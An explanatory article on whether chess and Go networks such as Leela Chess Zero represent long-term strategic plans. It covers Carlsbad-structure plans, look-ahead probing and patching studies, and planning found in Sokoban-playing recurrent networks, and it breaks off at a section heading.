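# How to detect a long-term strategic plan inside a chess or Go network

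## Strategic plans in chess and Go, and the networks that play these games

A strategic plan in chess or Go is an aim that a player pursues over many moves, such as weakening an enemy pawn, attacking the king or walling off a region of the board. Human players describe their own games in terms of plans, and commentators describe games between computer programs the same way. A strong program built on a neural network often plays as if it followed a plan. For example, it may prepare a pawn advance for ten moves before making it. Interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute between input and output, can be used to investigate whether anything inside the network corresponds to the plan. The moves alone cannot show this, because a program that chose a good move afresh each time could play the same game as one with a stored aim.

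### Tactics and plans

A tactic is a short line of play in which each move makes a threat so direct that the opponent has few replies, often only one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives a typical example, in which White puts a knight where Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The line is three plies long (a ply is one move by one player), and White can work it all out before moving the knight. The principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from a given position, and in a puzzle like this one it is the only line that matters.

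A plan cannot be calculated that way. In 1995 Anatoly Karpov, playing White against Joël Lautier in Dortmund, pushed a pawn to the square b4 on move 20, aiming to push it on to b5 and break up Black's pawns. He played b5 on move 27. Of his six moves in between, one (a neighbouring pawn to a4) prepared it directly. In the others he exchanged a bishop, advanced a central pawn and regrouped a knight. Nobody could have written down those fourteen plies in advance, since Lautier could have answered differently at almost every point, and Karpov could have played a4 two moves later and still been following the same plan. A player with a plan keeps the same aim but can vary the order and timing of the moves, which also depend on the opponent's replies. If the opponent makes the aim pointless, a good player drops it.

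### One pawn structure, three plans

Pawns are slow and never move backwards, so the pawn structure changes less than anything else on the board and largely decides which plans make sense. One much-studied structure comes from the Exchange Variation of the Queen's Gambit. White begins by putting pawns on d4 and c4, and Black answers with pawns on d5 and e6. White's c-pawn then captures on d5 and Black's e-pawn recaptures. A white pawn move to e3 and a black one to c6 complete the structure. (In chess notation the letters a to h name the columns, or files, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counted from White's side. N stands for a knight; a move without a capital letter is a pawn move, and three dots mark a move by Black.) With the pieces taken off, the board looks like this, White's pawns in capitals:

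```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p p . . . p p p
6  . . p . . . . .
5  . . . p . . . .
4  . . . P . . . .
3  . . . . P . . .
2  P P . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Chess players call this the Carlsbad structure, after a 1923 tournament. The pawns on d4 and d5 block each other. White has no pawn on the c-file, so White's rooks can press along it towards c6, and Black's rooks can press along the e-file towards e3. On the queenside, the left side of the diagram, White has two pawns against Black's three.

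The minority attack sends those two pawns against the three. White advances to b4 and b5, usually with a rook behind the pawn, and captures on c6. If Black recaptures with the b-pawn, the new pawn on c6 has no neighbouring pawn to protect it and stands on the same file as White's rooks. If Black captures on b5 instead, the pawn on d5 loses its support, as the Lichess article *The Main Plans In The Carlsbad Structure* explains. *Lesson 12*, from a chess course on a university website, cites the chess theorist Aron Nimzowitsch to explain why White attacks where it has fewer pawns. In his view, White's pawns are free to advance and hit the base of Black's chain, and this freedom matters more than their number. The gain comes many moves after the attack begins. When Yasser Seirawan played this kind of attack against Mikhail Tal in 1983, he pushed to b5 on move 18 and captured Black's weak c-pawn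 on move 33.

White's second option is the central break. White develops a knight to e2 so that a pawn can go to f3, and then pushes the e-pawn to e4. If Black captures on e4, the f-pawn recaptures and White has two pawns side by side in the centre. Without the pawn on f3, White would have to recapture with a piece and be left with an isolated pawn on d4.

White can also attack the king by putting a knight on e5, supporting it with a pawn on f4, and bringing more pieces and pawns forward on the kingside, where Black has castled. Semkov (2025), in *Squeezing the QGD*, a handbook for White, calls this the most logical plan in the position. White has to prepare it, though, because short tactics can stop it. In the position that *The Main Plans In The Carlsbad Structure* discusses, Black can answer an immediate Ne5 with ...Ng4, and f4 then fails because the black knight takes on e3. Semkov recommends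 a set-up that includes the quiet move h3, which keeps the knight out of g4.

All three plans start from the same pawn structure, so you can't tell from the structure alone which one White will follow. Seeing one more move may not be enough either. The move f3 prepares the central break, but Bauer's *The Carlsbad Pawn Structure Revisited* lists f3 together with g4 as play on the kingside. A rook on b1 is usually a sign of the minority attack, but the article *Minority attack pawn structure* describes a game against Paul Keres in which Mikhail Botvinnik put a rook there and then switched to the centre.

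The choice depends mostly on the opponent's set-up. Semkov has the reader memorise the first eight to ten moves, for concrete tactical reasons, and pick a plan only afterwards. The placement of one black piece can decide the plan. For instance, Semkov advises against the minority attack when Black has a knight on d7, because the knight can go to b6 to meet it. If Black has driven White's bishop back to h4 with an early ...h6, White's knight belongs on e2, which favours the central break. Black also has plans, such as putting a knight on e4 and then attacking White's king, so White may have to choose again a few moves later.

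In Go, two players place stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The nearest counterpart in this game is a framework (moyo in Japanese), a loose outline of stones around a large area that one player hopes to turn into territory.

### How an AlphaZero-type program chooses a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program with the same design and one of the strongest chess programs in the world. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of Leela with the paper's new network won three tournaments that included Stockfish, the usual champion.

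Such a program consists of a neural network and a tree search. The network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability to each legal move, and a network used for this output is a policy network. The value head predicts the result of the game, in Leela as probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The tree search is a procedure outside the network that explores continuations and calls the network to judge the positions it reaches. At each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest score

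$$U_a = Q_a + c \, P_a \, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_a},$$

in a lighter notation than the one that Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, uses. Here $Q_a$ is the average value that the search has found for the move so far, $P_a$ is the policy's probability for it, $n_a$ counts how often the search has tried it, $n$ counts the tries of all moves in the position together, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for a move that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

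For example, suppose $c = 1.5$ and the search has made 100 tries so far. Move A has value 0.10, probability 0.5 and 80 tries, so it scores about 0.19. Move B has value 0.05, probability 0.3 and 20 tries, so it scores about 0.26. The search tries B next, although A has the higher value so far. A rollout is a continuation played out in this way, or by the policy alone without any search.

During training, the program plays games against itself using search. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network so that its policy matches the moves the search chose and its value head matches the games' results. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned from the stored searches of an earlier model, which has much the same effect.

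The policy is hard to interpret because training compresses into one immediate answer what a search found by trying out hundreds of positions. When the policy gives a high probability to b4 in the Exchange structure, the network may represent the coming attack on c6, or it may have no such representation and favour b4 because searches favoured it in similar positions. A running search is another source of play that looks planned, so Jenner and colleagues left it out and studied single passes through the network. The network still plays well without search. A bot that uses only a Leela policy has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, well above most amateurs though below the best humans.

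### Inside Leela Chess Zero

Recent versions of Leela are transformers, like today's language models, but they keep a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares instead of for each fragment of text. In the version that Jenner and colleagues studied, each list has 768 numbers, and 15 successive layers update the lists. These numbers are the network's activations. Within each layer, 24 components called attention heads carry information between squares. Some mostly link squares a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishop or rook moves. Finally, the policy head scores every pair of start and destination squares. The score for pushing the pawn from b2 to b4 depends only on the final lists for b2 and b4.

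With this layout, the list for c6 is an obvious place to look for a representation of an attack on c6, though a plan isn't guaranteed to be stored in one square's list. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move is usually stored in the lists for the squares the move involves, and they used this to find traces of upcoming plies in tactical puzzles.

The program turns the board so that the side to move always appears at the same end, and it encodes the pieces as "own" and "opponent's" rather than white and black. Poupart notes that two similar boards can therefore have quite different encodings when a different player is to move. This complicates comparisons between successive positions, so anyone following White's plan through a game does better to compare only the positions with White to move.

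Many of these networks also receive the seven previous positions as input, along with the current one. The rules of chess hardly require this history, since the board, the side to move and a few facts about castling, en passant captures and repetitions determine everything that can still happen, but it can help with prediction. Monroe and colleagues also trained networks to predict human players' moves, and accuracy rose substantially when they added seven earlier boards, with no significant further gain from 31. They suggest that history helps because people form plans, so their earlier moves help predict later ones. Seven plies is short for a plan, and covers half the distance between Karpov's two pawn pushes.

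Jenner and colleagues wanted to experiment on slightly altered positions, and inventing a matching false history for each one would have been awkward. Leaving the history blank usually made little difference to the original network's output, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with and without history, and then gave it only the present board. The fine-tuned version plays as well as the original. Its activations depend only on the present position and nothing carries over from earlier moves, which restricts what it could mean for the network to be committed to a plan.

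### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a specific fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. To build one for the minority attack, a researcher would collect many positions, record the activations for each, note whether White went on to play b5, and fit the weights to that label. Testing the probe on positions left out of training then shows whether it has learned anything general. The researcher can also train the same probe on a network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with theirs. If it is nearly as accurate there, its accuracy comes from the probe itself or the raw position, not from anything the network has learned. Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

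Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on one position and then on a slightly different one, for example with a single pawn removed, and saves the activations from the second run. The researcher then runs the first position again, but overwrites the activations at one chosen place, such as the list for c6 after layer 10, with the saved ones and lets the computation continue. If the move probabilities change sharply, the output depended on something in the overwritten activations. The choice of the second position matters a great deal, because the test can only detect information that differs between the two positions.

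Steering also changes the activations, but by adding a direction to them instead of copying them from another run. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, which the researcher multiplies by a chosen strength before adding it. One way to get a direction is to average the activations over positions in which White went on to play b5, then subtract the average over positions in which White went on to play e4. If adding this direction in a new position makes the network play towards b5 over the following moves, the direction is related to that choice. A change in the moves is not enough evidence by itself, because the network may just play badly if the strength is too high.

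Researchers often measure the effects of such changes in log odds. For a move with probability $p$, the log odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a patch that lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88, which takes a move from 50% to about 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to about 58%, or from 99% to about 94%. The losses are 37, 32 and 5 percentage points, with smaller changes near the ends of the scale. All three are equal shifts in the network's output when measured in log odds, which makes results from different positions easier to average.

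### Three definitions of a plan

These tools can find a plan only if "plan" is defined in a way that measurements can test. Three definitions are reasonable. Under the target definition, a plan is a board state that the network's play is directed at, such as a pawn break or an attack on the king. Under the stability definition, a plan is an internal representation of an aim that stays the same over many moves until there is a reason to change it. Under the sequence definition, a plan is a series of moves that is better explained by one shared aim than by separate choices.

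## What tests of tactical look-ahead measure, and why they do not reach plans

The best evidence that a chess network represents anything about the future comes from tests of look-ahead. A network looks ahead if it represents particular later moves and uses them to choose its current one. Jenner and colleagues used positions with short tactical lines in their tests, and later researchers have mostly done the same.

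### A sacrifice, a capture and a mate

The main example is a three-ply knight sacrifice. The knight moves to g6 and checks the king on h8, the pawn on h7 has to capture the knight, and the rook moves from d4 to h4 and mates along the opened h-file. The sacrifice just loses a knight unless the rook move works. So if a network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, it should hold some information about a rook on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

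To collect test positions, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a known principal variation of at least three plies. They wanted puzzles that simple pattern matching could not solve, so they compared Leela, which has 109 million parameters, with a small network of 390,000. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability of more than 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be obvious enough that even the small network gave it at least 50%, because otherwise the third ply would depend on the reply and be hard to predict.

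About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. In 83% of them, the opponent replies by moving to the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. Most of the effects below are weaker in puzzles without such a capture.

Activation patching requires a second position for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that made the position clearly better for the solver, since these often left a queen to capture. They then chose the remaining candidate that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The two positions therefore differ in a detail that decides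 whether the combination works and that a weak player would overlook. In the knight example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook on h4 and the king.

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log odds of the solution fell. In early layers, the altered square has the largest effect because the two runs hardly differ anywhere else yet. In late layers, the largest effect comes from the target square of the first ply (g6 in the example), which the policy head uses to score the move. In between, the target square of the third ply stands out. Patching it in layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averages only 0.55. The target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, and the researchers are unsure why.

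Something has to carry the information from h4 to g6. Among the network's 360 attention heads, patching picked out one, L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer. A head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and the weight controls how much information flows between the two. In 29.8% of the puzzles the largest weight in L12H12 is the one that links the third ply's target to the first ply's target. Setting this single number to zero lowers the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. (In puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, the other 4,095 matter more.)

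The network also seems to compute what the third ply would achieve. In each puzzle, the researchers blocked the information that the moving piece's heads carry away from the third ply's target square. If the third ply moves a rook to h4, for example, they blocked what the rook heads carry away from h4. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose line continues beyond the third ply.

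The probe has the same structure as L12H12. Let $h_y$ be the activations for square $y$ after a given layer, and let $t_1$ be the target square of the first ply, which the researchers take from the policy. Two learned matrices, $U$ and $V$, reduce each list of 768 numbers to 32, and each square gets the score

$$r_y = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}).$$

The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the target of the third ply. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece comes from. After training on 70% of the puzzles, using activations taken after layer 12, the target probe was right in 92% of the others. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%.

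Comparison with a random network is a lenient test, because the right square might be predictable from the board and the first move without any look-ahead. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a harder test on an image-generating network that draws its next move on a picture of the board. Probes on this network's activations predicted the opponent's reply and the follow-up better than a description of the board that included the true first move. The researchers also excluded from the labels any square that an earlier move had used, so a probe could not succeed just by finding the move being drawn.

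These results are good evidence that Leela represents the third ply in puzzles of this kind, but we can infer little from them about ordinary positions. In the discussion under the LessWrong post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms were much less prevalent in random positions, based on informal checks, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions.

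### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh plies. It gives each puzzle a code that shows which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice has the code 112 because the first two plies land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. If all three squares differ, the code is 123.

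How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on this code. Patching the fifth ply's target square has a strong effect in puzzles with the code 11223, where the opponent captures twice and the solver then moves to a new square. It has hardly any effect in puzzles with the code 11233, where the fifth ply lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Probe accuracy falls with each further ply by the solver, and for the seventh ply it is only slightly better than on a random network. L12H12 also carries information from these later squares, mostly in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, contributes more in the other lines.

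Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternative lines, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. The test required puzzles in which Leela divides its probability between two first moves, each followed by a nearly forced reply and a nearly forced third ply. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third ply's target in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as you'd expect if the two lines compete. However, the results are averages over small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and Leela's probability was often less evenly split than intended. This is the closest the look-ahead tests come to examining a choice between plans, but each branch is still a short forced line.

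### Solutions that the network represents but does not play

A network may not play a good continuation even when a probe finds it in the activations. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek switched off the later layers of Leela and let the policy head choose a move from an earlier layer's output. In thousands of puzzles, the earlier layer chose the solution but the complete network chose a different move. They call these forgotten puzzles.

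Nearly the same filter as in the original study yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Look-ahead was intact in the forgotten puzzles. The third ply's target square again had an unusually large effect, L12H12 again linked that square to the first ply's target square, and probes identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the chosen move in 97.0% of cases. In most of the forgotten puzzles, the solution was still the top choice just before the last component of the last layer.

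Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to play safe. They took measures such as king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish, and for each one calculated the direction in the activations that makes the network favour moves that improve it. Then they steered against these directions. The best setting, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

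This is good evidence that the tendency matters, but the steering may do more than release suppressed solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that the network had solved without steering. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive network will score better on them for several reasons. The training objective doesn't explain the original errors, because the search that produces Leela's training data would devote 93.1% of its tries to the correct move.

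Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar lapse in BT4, a newer Leela network. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, raises the probability to 91.7%. The researchers trace the low probability to features that overrate White's need to defend.

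A probe for a strategic plan could run into the same problem. Suppose it detects in layer 10 that the push to b5 is coming. The last layers may still shift the output towards moves that have nothing to do with b5, so the probe's predictions have to be checked against the moves the network plays. The tendency towards safety is closer to strategy than to tactics, but it is not a plan, because it applies in all sorts of positions, whereas a player's choice of plan depends on the position.

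### The features behind a move

All these probes look for something the researcher named in advance. Lin and colleagues avoided this by training substitutes for BT4's components. Each substitute reproduces a component's output as a sum of learned features, using only 30 of 16,384 available features on any square. The researchers then worked out what a feature stands for from the squares where it is most active, and removed features one at a time to see which moves and later features depended on them.

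For the knight sacrifice on g6, this method found a group of features for rook attacks, active on h4, and a later feature that passes their information to g6. Jenner and colleagues had found the same route in a different network, but this method found it without a probe trained for that purpose.

The interpreted features that Lin and colleagues list mostly represent tactical or geometric facts, such as an enemy knight, an available capture, a threat of mate, or the squares a bishop can reach. None represents a pawn break or a long-term weakness. Monroe and colleagues trained a similar decomposition on their network for predicting human moves, and many of its features correspond to forks and pins. Strategic features may still exist, because Lin and colleagues' list is a small selection, and each entry had to pass a check by a written rule that a program can apply to a single board. Such a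 rule is harder to write for an intention than for a knight's reach.

One of their examples has a positional side. BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The features behind it relate to opening the d-file for a rook, developing a bishop to g2, and a later queen check. These could be parts of a plan, but the analysis covers only one decision, so it can't show whether any of them persists over the following moves.

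### Look-ahead or stored patterns?

When Jenner and colleagues discussed their results on LessWrong, a commenter suggested that Leela may instead have stored a very large number of patterns that each span several moves. It could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also have learned exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its performance, and a probe could read the third ply from the network.

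In an unfamiliar position, a procedure that plays through the moves and judges the result can find a defence that never occurred in training, but a stored pattern can't. Jenner replied that these are two ends of a spectrum. A mechanism might work for only one exact arrangement of pieces, or for its mirror image too, or for any rook mate, or for any trapped piece. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and pointed to attention heads that perform the same function across many positions.

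The commenter later tested the network on 1,895 composed problems, which look unlike normal games and have only one winning move. The network chose the right first move in just over half, but in those problems its value head put the chance of winning at only about 40%, whether the mate was short or long. A player who had seen the mate would be almost certain of winning. Composed problems are very hard, so the network may have chosen many of the right first moves without finding the mate that follows. That would explain the low estimates without ruling out look-ahead in easier positions.

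The later papers partly support both sides. Cruz found that L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at the start of a line or two plies later, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But specialised patterns would also produce the strong dependence on captures and checkmates, and Cruz says that the experiments cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Lin and colleagues identified a feature that marks the squares an enemy rook defends. When they copied its activation onto h7 in the position with the overlooked mate, the probability of the queen capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network evidently combines general facts about what pieces can do, as Jenner suggested. Given the forgotten puzzles, critics cannot treat a wrong move as proof that the network failed to represent the right line.

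*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) cites another transformer, which plays standard chess without search at a rating of 2750 but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. The pieces move as usual, so a general look-ahead procedure should still help, although it would rely on poorer judgements of unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) presents tests for such situations. One checks whether a network still produces legal moves, which requires much less than look-ahead.

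Leela seems to use information about specific later moves in forcing positions, through components that it reuses. Nobody has shown that it runs a general search. Whether it calculates the knight sacrifice or relies on a stored pattern has limited bearing on plans, because both concern one short line.

### Why a plan escapes these tests

Suppose White has reached the Carlsbad structure and intends the minority attack, whose main step is the push to b5. The look-ahead tests use labels taken from a unique best line, and a quiet position has none, since both sides usually have several moves of about equal value. If Black has two equally likely replies that call for different answers, no probe can predict White's next move more than half the time, however much the network represents. The puzzle filter removes such positions for this reason. Jenner and colleagues first considered probing for future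 boards, but one obstacle was that several future boards may be plausible at once.

The probe also has to predict the move at a fixed ply, but a plan often doesn't determine exactly when a move will be played. Suppose, as an invented example, that White plays b5 in 80% of the likely continuations: on the fourth move from now in 10% of them, the fifth in 20%, the sixth in 25%, the seventh in 15% and the eighth in 10%. A probe for White's sixth move could give b5 a probability of at most 25%, and might well predict another move. The probe would then appear to fail even if the network had a firm plan to play b5. Karpov played b5 fourteen plies after b4, and even in forced lines the probes lose almost all their accuracy by the seventh ply.

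Move order makes this worse. If White wants to make five useful moves before b5 and can play them in any order, there are 120 possible orders, and White's second move from now (the third ply) can be any of the five. A third-ply probe treats these as five different answers, although the plan is the same. It also gives different plans the same label when they share a preparatory move, as two of White's plans share f3.

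Patching experiments have their own difficulty because they measure the change in the log odds of a single move. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patch lowers the probability of a rook move to b1 from 40% to 15% and raises that of the pawn move a4 from 20% to 45%. The log odds of the rook move fall by 1.33, which would count as a large effect in the puzzle experiments. But both moves prepare b5, and their combined probability is still 60%, so the plan may not have changed. Conversely, castling is useful in both the minority attack and the central break, so a patch that replaces one plan with the other might not change the probability of castling.

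The choice of altered positions has the same bias. Moving Black's knight away from d7 may change which plan is best for White, as Semkov's advice suggests. But if White's next move is the same under both plans, its probability doesn't fall below 10%, and the filter discards the pair. A test for plans needs pairs of positions with different best plans, whether or not the next move also differs.

Finally, the experiments test for information one square at a time. This suits single moves, since each move's score depends on only two squares. An attack on the king involves many squares, and a network might store the attack's overall direction on all 64. Lin and colleagues found features in the last layer that tend to be active on every square when the network rates the position as nearly won or nearly lost. If a plan were stored this way, overwriting the list for one square would leave 63 copies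 untouched, and patching would have almost no effect.

### A label without a date

Better labels would avoid several of these faults. Instead of predicting the third ply, the probe could predict whether a white pawn will ever reach b5. The researcher can label each position just by checking how the game continued. This is a serious alternative, because probes for single squares, with labels that don't specify when an event happens, found long plans in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

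The new label fixes three of the faults. It doesn't require a unique best line, it doesn't depend on when the push comes, and it treats all 120 move orders as the same answer. In the invented example above, the probe can now assign b5 a probability of 80%, whereas the probe that also had to predict the timing could reach only 25%.

Changing the probe's label doesn't change how patching measures effects, so the outcome is still a single move. To test whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, the researcher would have to change the activations and then check whether the pawn reaches b5 over the following moves, which requires a different patching design.

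The restriction to single squares also remains if the probe reads only the list for b5. Letting it read all 64 lists would solve this for the pawn push, but an attack on the king has no single square whose later occupation could serve as the label.

The undated label also introduces a problem because it records an event, which in chess depends on both players. If Black sees the minority attack coming and stops it, the pawn never reaches b5 and the label is "no", even though White had the plan. In another game, White may push the pawn to b5 only to chase away a black knight that has landed on c6. The label is then "yes", although White had no such plan when the probe made its prediction. Sokoban has no opponent, so what happens is closer to what the player intended.

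A probe can also predict the event without finding any aim. Suppose White plays b5 in 70% of games that have a white pawn on b4 and a rook behind it. A probe that detects only these two pieces can predict b5 in such positions and be right 70% of the time. Stronger evidence would require the probe to beat a predictor that receives the full board and White's next move, like the one in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. Even then, the probe might be reading an accurate forecast that the network recomputes at every position, rather than an aim that lasts from one move to the next.

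## Networks in which a plan has been found: Sokoban and language models

To tell whether a network is aiming for b5 or only forecasting it, a researcher has to change the network's internal representation of b5 and see how it plays. The change should lead to different moves and a different result if b5 was an aim, but should leave the network's play unaffected if it was only a forecast. Researchers have made such changes in networks that play Sokoban and in language models, and the networks often carried out the altered plan.

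### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box moves it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and the level is unsolvable unless that corner is a target. The levels in the studies below have an 8-by-8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The puzzle is a popular test of planning because one push can block the way for another box many steps later.

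In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Like Leela, it keeps a list of numbers for each square, with 32 numbers in each of its three layers. It is also recurrent, which Leela is not, meaning that it carries these numbers from one step to the next and updates them. It runs through its three layers three times before each step, and each run is called a tick.

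The DRC learned by trial and reward, without a simulator of the game or a search procedure. It solves 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on. On harder levels it does better if it has to stand still for the first few steps, which gives it extra time to compute. A network that plans would benefit from that time, but the improvement is only indirect evidence of planning. Bush and colleagues therefore required that the network form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

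### Reading a route from the activations

Bush and colleagues expected the network to store its plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to test this. Agent approach direction records whether the player will step onto a given square later in the level and, if so, from which direction the next time. Box push direction records whether the player will push a box off the square and, if so, which way the next push will go. Both concepts have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could fill in the labels only after a level had ended, by checking what the player had done. The labels say nothing about timing, just like a label that records whether a white pawn will ever reach b5. (Probes for the action at a fixed number of steps ahead did much worse.)

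For each possible value $k$, the probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, and computes the score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g_{x,y},$$

where $g_{x,y}$ stands for the network's 32 numbers for the square at column $x$ and row $y$. The highest score is the prediction. Five values with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, far too few for the probe to work out a route by itself. It also sees nothing but the numbers for one square, so if it can tell that a box will leave this square to the right, the network must already have brought that information there.

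Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most of the true cases of a label without many false positives. The probes scored far higher than the same kind of probe given the square's contents instead of the activations. That baseline is easy to beat, since the contents of one square reveal little about a route. A more informative result is that the probes hardly improved when they also received the activations of the eight neighbouring squares, so the network stores the information about each square in that square's own list.

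When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short route that would not have worked for a box, then a longer one that did. Bush and colleagues offer such examples as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. These are only examples, but a measurement supports them. When the network had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' F1 scores kept rising although nothing on the board had changed, so the network was still improving its prediction of its own later actions.

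### Planting a different route

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the player can walk either route to reach the boxes. In the other, the player can push one of the boxes along either route to its target. Without interference, the network takes the short route.

The researchers then steered the network with the probe's own weights. To make it represent value $k$ for a square, they added the weights to the activations there:

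$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

They added the weights for "never" on squares of the short route and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route, but specified nothing about the rest of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

| Planted route | Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
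|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random weights are surprisingly high, and they varied a lot between the five sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can make the long one more attractive. Pushing a network off its preferred route is therefore weak evidence that the probe found something the network uses. Only the gap between trained and random weights shows this, and that gap is large, particularly in the last layer. After the edit, the probes also read a new path from the activations, including squares that the researchers had not edited.

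These levels are simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on their own DRC. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They say that a network causally represents a plan only if a simple probe can read the future actions from the current activations, and if changing those activations makes the network take the actions that the probe now reads from them.

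Their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4% on hard levels, and it predicted pushes 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy, much further ahead than the look-ahead probes reach in Leela. For the edits, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$. If $h$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe's weights, the edited activations are

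$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Over about 24,000 test cases, the box moved in the planted direction 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures can be explained by the network's tendency to avoid pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. Once the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually dropped a planted plan that was worse than its own, although it would follow either of two equally good routes.

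A strong network should abandon a bad plan, so an experimenter who plants a hopeless minority attack and sees it disappear learns very little. A chess test is fairer if it uses positions in which two plans are about equally good.

Edits to the player's own path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% under the more generous count, whereas Bush and colleagues' edits worked over 90% of the time. The difference is probably due to the levels. In the handmade levels, the player can walk a long way without touching a box. On hard levels, the player mostly walks to get into position for the next push, and the representation of the player's path has little influence while the player is pushing a box.

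### How the network builds a route

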